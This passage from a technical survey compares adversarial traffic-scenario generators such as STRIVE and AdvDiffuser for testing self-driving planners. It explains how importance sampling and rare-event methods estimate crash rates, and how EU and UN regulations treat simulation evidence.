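Comparisons are reasonably fair within a row but not between rows. STRIVE's rate ranges from 10% to 53% depending on who ran it and what they counted. Its reported time per scenario is 9.53 s in the Adv-BMT study and 6 to 7 minutes in its own. Even in unaltered nuScenes scenes, rule-based planners crashed in 1.2% of cases in the STRIVE study and 8.45% in the AdvDiffuser study. STRIVE's own test also used only scenes chosen as promising.

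*LD-Scene* (2025), another guided diffusion system, fixes the adversary as the car nearest to the ego vehicle at the start, whereas STRIVE's search can switch to a different car. Switching gives STRIVE more chances to cause a crash, so a comparison between the two reflects how each selects the adversary as well as how their generators perform. The Conditional Flow-VAE study uses data that belong to Waabi, so outsiders cannot repeat the test.

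Within single studies, danger and plausibility sometimes trade off. In the RiskFlow test, increasing the number of steered agents from two to ten raised STRIVE's collision rate from about 49% to 56% of scenes and lowered its realism score from 0.62 to 0.14. In the AdvDiffuser test, AdvSim caused the most crashes, and its traffic moved less naturally than that of STRIVE or AdvDiffuser. But Adv-RL had the least natural traffic and caused hardly more crashes than STRIVE, so less natural driving did not always mean more crashes.

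Part of the trade-off comes from how researchers measure realism. Half of RiskFlow's realism score is the distance from recorded paths, which penalizes even a natural cut-in if the recorded driver stayed in lane.

### Crashes that nobody could avoid

If cars close in on the ego vehicle from all sides, a crash shows nothing about its planner, and Rempe and colleagues argue that such cases are not useful for testing or improving the planner. They found that unavoidable crashes were most common when another car hit the ego vehicle from behind, and they attribute these mostly to the following driver's negligence.

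STRIVE's check can err in both directions, however. It searches for an escape with full knowledge of what the adversary will do. Suppose a car travelling 5 m/s slower than the ego vehicle pulls in 2 m ahead of it. The gap closes in 0.4 s, less than the half second drivers need just to release the accelerator. The search can still pass this scenario as avoidable, because the ego vehicle would have been safe if it had slowed by 5 m/s over the previous 3 s, even though there was no visible reason to slow. The UN rule on cut-ins better reflects what a real driver can know, because it applies only after the other car's sideways movement has been visible for a set time.

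The opposite error arises because the escape has to be probable under the traffic model, which was trained on ordinary driving. Full braking and sharp swerves are rare in that data, so the check may discard a scenario that an emergency manoeuvre would have solved.

Conditional Flow-VAE avoids much of this problem by learning from real events that ended without a collision. This does not guarantee that a collision is avoidable in every generated scenario, but it is a better starting point than an adversary trained to hit the ego vehicle. The model can only imitate the kinds of danger in its examples, mainly cut-ins and hard braking.

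Whether a crash can be avoided also depends on the planning software. STRIVE's rule-based planner could not change lanes, and most of the head-on crashes occurred under every setting the team tried. A filter based on what a car could do keeps these crashes, which exposed the planner's main design flaw, but one based on what this planner could do would have removed them.

Some unavoidable crashes may also be worth keeping. Software that brakes hard before an inevitable impact is safer than software that does not, but a test that counts only collisions gives both the same score.

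### Whether generated failures help other software

A scenario generated to make one planner fail may also make another fail, and retraining a planner on generated failures may make it safer.

Xie and colleagues tested whether attacks developed against one driving model work on another. When they moved attacks from learned driving models to the rule-based planner, AdvSim's collision rate fell from 18.5% to about 16%, and STRIVE's from 10.3% to between 9.6% and 10.0%. AdvDiffuser's stayed at 11.0% or rose to 11.5%. AdvDiffuser's attacks therefore transferred best relative to their original collision rate, but AdvSim's still caused more crashes.

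For retraining, the STRIVE team tuned its rule-based planner by trying many parameter settings and keeping the one with the fewest collisions. The table shows the results on held-out scenes:

| Tuning | Crashes in ordinary scenes | Crashes in generated scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary scenes only | 4.6% | 68.6% |
| Ordinary and generated scenes | 6.0% | 51.4% |
| Separate settings for dangerous situations | 4.6% | 54.3% |

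Tuning the planner on both kinds of scene reduced crashes in generated scenes by a quarter but increased them in ordinary driving. The average impact speed of the remaining crashes in generated scenes also rose from 10.5 to 13.9 m/s. The team then gave the planner a second set of parameters and a network that decides which set to use from the last 2 s of traffic. This kept most of the improvement without making ordinary driving worse.

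Liu and colleagues trained a driving policy by reinforcement learning on 500 Waymo scenes, with or without one generated crash added per scene. On 100 unaltered Waymo scenes, the collision rate was 14% without generated crashes, 13% with crashes from STRIVE, 12% with those from SEAL, another adversarial generator, and 11% with those from Adv-BMT. On 100 of Adv-BMT's own crash scenarios, the rates were 30%, 29%, 31% and 25%, respectively.

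The improvement on unaltered scenes is the better evidence because those scenes did not come from Adv-BMT. It averaged three fewer collisions per 100 scenes over eight training runs. With a spread of about two points in each group, that difference is probably not due to chance, but the one-point lead over SEAL could be. When the generator instead attacked the policy's latest driving throughout training, the collision rate on unaltered scenes fell to 9%, compared with 10% for an older method, CAT, in the same set-up. Both had a 22% collision rate on Adv-BMT's scenarios.

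Both teams measured the improvement on dangerous scenes made by their own generator. A planner can learn a particular adversary's patterns, such as always approaching at a certain angle, without becoming better at real emergencies. A stronger test would retrain a planner on generated scenarios and run it through real near misses that the generator had never trained on. Waabi's held-out dangerous scenes would suit this test, but Gong and colleagues used them only to score the generator.

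## From generated scenarios to a crash rate

A single crash in a generated scenario proves that the software can fail, provided the scenario could happen on a real road. Crashes that a generator has provoked are not enough on their own to show how many times the software will crash per million kilometres.

Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha (2019), in *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, use the term falsification for the search for any failure at all. They warn that it often returns exotic adversarial scenarios, while the failures that most need fixing are less exotic and more frequent. To tell these apart, a developer needs the exposure of each type of scenario, which is how often it occurs in real driving:

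crash rate = Σ (exposure of a type × probability of a crash in that type)

Suppose one type of scenario occurs once in 10 million km, and the driving software crashes the car in half of those cases. Another type occurs once every 100 km, and the software crashes the car in one in 1,000 cases. The first type adds 0.00000005 crashes per km and the second adds 0.00001, or 200 times as many. A search for crashes would find the first type much sooner.

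### Counting crashes on the road

Road testing needs no estimate of exposure, because every type of scenario occurs at its natural frequency, but it requires driving a very long distance. If the software's true crash rate is r per mile, the chance of driving m miles without a crash is about e^(−rm). This falls to 5% at about m = 3 / r, so showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below r takes about 3 / r miles without a crash.

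In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) put the crash rate of US drivers at about 1.9 × 10⁻⁶ per mile. Showing that an autonomous vehicle matches that rate would take 1.6 million crash-free miles. Deaths occur roughly once per 100 million miles, so showing the same for deaths would take 300 million miles without one. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take about 96 deaths, or nearly 10 billion miles. Norden and colleagues quote Kalra and Paddock's estimate of hundreds of millions of miles, and in some cases hundreds of billions. Each software update also changes the system that those miles were meant to test.

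### Weighting generated crashes

Importance sampling reduces the number of tests by making dangerous scenarios more common and then correcting for it. If p(x) is the probability of scenario x in real traffic and q(x) its probability in the test, the estimate from n runs is

crash rate ≈ (1/n) · Σ crash(xᵢ) · p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)

where crash(xᵢ) is 1 if run i ends in a crash and 0 otherwise. Suppose cut-ins occur in 1 in 1,000 real situations, and an engineer steers the generator so that they occur in 1 in 10 generated ones. Each generated cut-in then has a weight of 0.001 / 0.1 = 0.01. If 1,000 runs produce 20 crashes, all of them in cut-ins, the rate is 20 × 0.01 / 1,000 = 0.0002, or one crash in 5,000 situations.

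The random error of this estimate is about 22%. Without steering, the same precision would take about 100,000 runs, because only about one ordinary run in 1,000 contains a cut-in.

An error in the assumed real frequency carries over into the estimated crash rate. If cut-ins really occur in 1 in 500 situations, each weight should be 0.02 and the crash rate is 0.0004. Running more tests reduces the random error but not this one. The weight also assumes that generated cut-ins differ from real ones only in number. If the steering also makes short gaps more common among the cut-ins, the estimate is too high.

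Steering also makes the rest of the estimate less precise. The other 900 runs have a weight of 0.999 / 0.9 = 1.11 each, so a single crash among them would add 0.0011 to the estimate, more than five times what all the cut-in crashes add together.

The method requires q(x) to be above zero for every scenario that can occur and lead to a crash, as Feng and colleagues state in their derivation. A generator with mode collapse breaks this condition. If it never produces a cut-in followed by hard braking, the estimate omits those crashes, and the omission can't be detected from the results.

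### What each family can supply

Weighting by type requires only the frequency of cut-ins, but weighting individual scenarios requires the probability of each one under both ordinary and steered traffic. In closed loop, the developer divides the probability of the agents' moves under ordinary traffic by their probability under steered traffic at each time step, then multiplies these ratios to get the weight. The driving software's moves have the same probability in both, so they cancel, and the developer can treat the software as a black box.

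Autoregressive models suit this best because they give an exact probability for each of their own tokens. If the token that starts a cut-in has a probability of 0.05 in ordinary traffic and the test raises it to 0.5, a run in which the car cuts in has a weight of 0.05 / 0.5 = 0.1, and a run in which it stays in its lane has a weight of 0.95 / 0.5 = 1.9.

A run's weight is a product over its tokens, so it can vary widely when steering changes many of them. In an 8 s rollout with 20 agents and 16 tokens each, random changes of about 10% to every token's probability would typically shift the weight by a factor of 6, and changes of 30% by a factor of about 200. A few runs then dominate the estimate, so steering should change only a few tokens. Traffic models like SMART often draw from only the few dozen most likely tokens, which is also a problem because it gives every rarer token a probability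 of zero.

A variational autoencoder gives only a lower bound on a scenario's log-probability, and the bound may be tighter for some scenarios than for others. If the bound is 1 nat too low for one scenario and 3 nats too low for another, the second appears about 7 times (e²) too rare relative to the first.

For a diffusion model, a program can estimate a scenario's probability better than the bound does by reversing a sampler that adds no fresh noise, though this takes many network calls. The program traces the scenario back to its starting noise, computes that noise's probability from the Gaussian formula, and corrects for how much the path stretches or squeezes the space. Guidance changes the distribution, so a guided sample needs a separate calculation. A plain adversarial network gives no probability for a scenario.

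A developer can sometimes avoid this problem by weighting the random inputs instead of the scenarios. Autoencoders, adversarial networks and diffusion models all start from Gaussian numbers with known probabilities. If the developer draws a latent z from a Gaussian centred on 2 instead of 0, its weight is e^(2 − 2z), which is 0.14 at z = 2 and 0.02 at z = 3. This works only if the inputs are drawn at random from a known distribution. Searches such as STRIVE's do not draw inputs this way, so the crashes they find cannot be weighted this way.

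### Exact probabilities of rare events

When a model gives the exact probability of a scenario, that probability is exact only for the model's own traffic. Its accuracy for real traffic depends on the training data, which contain almost no crashes. The 103,354 segments in Waymo's motion data add up to about 574 hours. At 30 mph and the average US crash rate, the recording cars would average 0.03 crashes in that time. Even with a hundred other road users in view for each recording car, the data would contain only about three crashes.

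Training also does little to correct errors in rare probabilities. Suppose a dangerous move has a true probability of one in a million at each step. A model that assigns it one in 10,000 raises its average loss by about 0.00009 nats per step, and one that assigns it one in 100 million raises the loss by only about 0.000004 nats. Either error makes the crash rate from that move wrong by a factor of 100, but both increases are negligible compared with the loss from ordinary choices such as when to change lane.

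### A roundabout with a realistic crash rate

*Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism* (Yan, Zou and colleagues, 2023) provides the strongest evidence that learned traffic models can match real crash statistics. The study modelled a two-lane roundabout in Ann Arbor with the fourth-highest crash rate in Michigan. Roadside sensors recorded every vehicle's position 2.5 times a second, and the real crash data came from police reports from 2016 to 2020.

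Their simulator, NeuralNDE, combines several of these approaches. A transformer predicts a Gaussian distribution for each vehicle's next positions from the past 2 s, and the simulation samples from it at each step. A discriminator, trained alongside the transformer, discourages unrealistic driving. New vehicles arrive at the recorded rate, and each simulation lasts an hour unless a crash ends it early.

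This model drives realistically in ordinary traffic but crashes far too often. Yan and colleagues therefore add two parts that act just before a predicted crash:

- The safety mapping network adjusts the vehicles' movements to avoid the crash. It imitates a physics rule in which vehicles about to collide repel each other.
- The conflict critic lets some crashes happen anyway, with a set probability for each type of crash.

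In about 15,000 simulated hours, NeuralNDE produced 1.25 × 10⁻⁴ crashes per km, compared with 1.21 × 10⁻⁴ in reality. The mix of rear-end, sideswipe and angle crashes also closely matched the police reports.

These two matches are weaker evidence than they appear, because the team tuned the conflict critic's probabilities to reproduce the real crash rate and the real mix of crash types. If a trial run crashes five times too often, the procedure divides the overall acceptance probability by five and repeats the run. If rear-end crashes then make up 20% of simulated crashes but 40% of real ones, the procedure doubles their acceptance probability.

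NeuralNDE's other results are better evidence because this calibration did not directly target them. The model also reproduced crash severity, the distance between vehicles in near misses, and post-encroachment time, which is the time between one vehicle leaving a patch of road and another entering it. It matched the speeds and distances at which drivers yield on entering the roundabout much better than the rule-based simulator SUMO did.

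The calibration needs years of local crash records, so a developer cannot repeat it for a road without them. It also covers crashes between human drivers. If automated software replaces one driver, the mix of conflicts changes, and the same acceptance probabilities may no longer be right. Yan and colleagues note that people may drive differently around automated vehicles. The problem remains current. Rahmani and colleagues report that earlier surveys leave out validity under intervention, the requirement that traffic stay realistic when the ego vehicle does something new.

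### Fewer tests for the same estimate

NeuralNDE produces crashes at their natural frequency, so testing software in it still takes many runs. Feng and colleagues, from the same University of Michigan group, used importance sampling to reduce that number. In their system, nearly all vehicles follow ordinary driving patterns, and only selected vehicles make dangerous moves, at selected moments and with a learned probability. Most factors in the importance weight are therefore 1, which avoids the extreme weights that come from changing the probabilities of many moves.

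Reinforcement learning chooses the moves, with a reward that favours precise estimates over frequent crashes. Ordinary reinforcement learning fails because almost every step of driving is harmless and gives the network nothing to learn from. The team's method, dense deep reinforcement learning, discards the steps in which no crash is likely within about a second. In one experiment it removed 99.3% of steps, and the network learned to cause crashes, while the ordinary method learned nothing.

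The main test used 400 m drives on a two-lane highway. In ordinary simulated traffic, the software crashed in 1.58 × 10⁻⁷ of the drives. Estimating that rate with the chosen 30% margin of error at 90% confidence takes about 30 crashes, or about 190 million drives. The new method needed 91,000, about 2,100 times fewer. Crashes were about 20,000 times as frequent with this method, so each was given an average weight of about 1/20,000. For 25 km drives, the reduction was about 940-fold.

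Feng and colleagues also drove a real car on two test tracks, surrounded by virtual traffic. The estimates settled after 156 drives on one track and 117 on the other, compared with more than 20 million on each without the method.

The team calls its estimates unbiased, meaning that they agree on average with tests in its model of ordinary traffic. Any error in that model carries over to the estimates, and the track tests cannot reveal it because the other vehicles there were virtual. Yan and colleagues suggest replacing the traffic model with NeuralNDE, which would at least tie the ordinary crash rate to police records.

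A test that causes many crashes can still underestimate the crash rate. When the system gathered its training data with the same policy it was improving, the unweighted crash rate rose during training, but the weighted estimate was too low. The policy had probably concentrated on a few kinds of crash and almost stopped producing the others.

### Estimating the failure rate of a commercial system

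Norden and colleagues applied a related method to OpenPilot, a driver-assistance system from Comma AI that drivers had used for more than 10 million miles. They ran its perception, planning and control software in CARLA on about 1 km of highway, with five other vehicles and varying weather. Each run lasted up to 10 s, and they counted a time to collision below 0.1 s as a failure.

Adaptive multilevel splitting approaches a rare event in stages. At each stage it discards the safest runs, replaces them with copies of the more dangerous ones and varies the copies slightly. Suppose one run in ten comes within 2 s of a collision, one in ten of those comes within 1 s, and two further stages each keep one in ten. The probability of passing all four stages is 0.1⁴, or one in 10,000, but no stage requires finding anything rarer than one in ten.

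OpenPilot failed in about one run in 10,000. At 20 m/s a run covers 200 m, so this is one failure per 2,000 km, or about 1,250 miles. A second generative model, trained on the failures found in this way, needed about a hundredth as many simulations as plain random testing to reach the same precision. The failure rate was checked with 160,000 runs of plain random testing, which would contain only about 16 failures, so the reference value is itself uncertain by about a quarter.

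The test also revealed a fault to repair in the planner. In low sun, the perception software correctly reported high uncertainty about the position of the car ahead, but the planner made poor use of that warning and accelerated into the car. Failures due to rain were typically twice as probable under the model as those due to sun.

The estimated rate of one failure per 1,250 miles is less useful than the list of faults. At that rate, OpenPilot's 10 million miles would have included about 8,000 failures. Attentive drivers would have prevented many of them, and radar, which most equipped cars have but CARLA could not simulate, might have prevented others. The simulated weather and traffic may also have been harsher than what OpenPilot's users encounter. Norden and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate is biased if the model of ordinary traffic is wrong, and that validating such a model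 is an open research problem.

### What regulators ask of simulation

The original text of the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) suggests an indicative target of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation for new automated vehicles, based on accident data for buses, coaches, lorries and cars. Showing with 95% confidence that vehicles meet this target by driving alone would take 30 million hours without a death, or more than three years for 1,000 vehicles running day and night. Manufacturers may use other measures if they can show that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk compared with human driving in similar services.

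The same regulation also sets tests in which a single failure matters. Its cut-in rule has the same form as the one in UN Regulation 157, including the 0.72 s of visibility. In the running example, where the speed difference is 5 m/s, the system must avoid a collision if the time to collision is above about 0.67 s, which is a gap of 3.3 m. A single generated collision above that limit is a breach, however rarely the scenario occurs on the road.

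Exposure matters for the wider claim about risk. Manufacturers have to document how they generate any scenarios beyond the regulation's list and support their assumptions with evidence such as recorded driving, accident data and studies of realistic behaviour. Anyone relying on the figure of 1 in 1,000 for cut-ins would therefore have to justify it. The parameters of critical scenarios should not be limited to values already observed, which allows for generated ones. A separate part of the regulation sets principles for judging whether a virtual toolchain is credible, and the UN regulation on driver assistance, in the version that EUR-Lex publishes, has an annex on the same subject.

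The EU amended its regulation in March 2026. According to Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment* (2026), the changes add provisions for automated valet parking and remove the limit on the number of such vehicles that can gain approval.

The UN rules for self-driving cars adopted on 24 June 2026 take effect in January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). The law firm Sidley explains in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) that the draft Global Technical Regulation requires a manufacturer to present a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that the vehicle is safe enough to sell. The rules do not rest on one numerical threshold, but a crash rate from simulation can be part of the safety case. An amendment proposed in June 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs,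 would require manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each simulation toolchain. For a learned traffic model, that should include the roads and behaviours missing from its training data.
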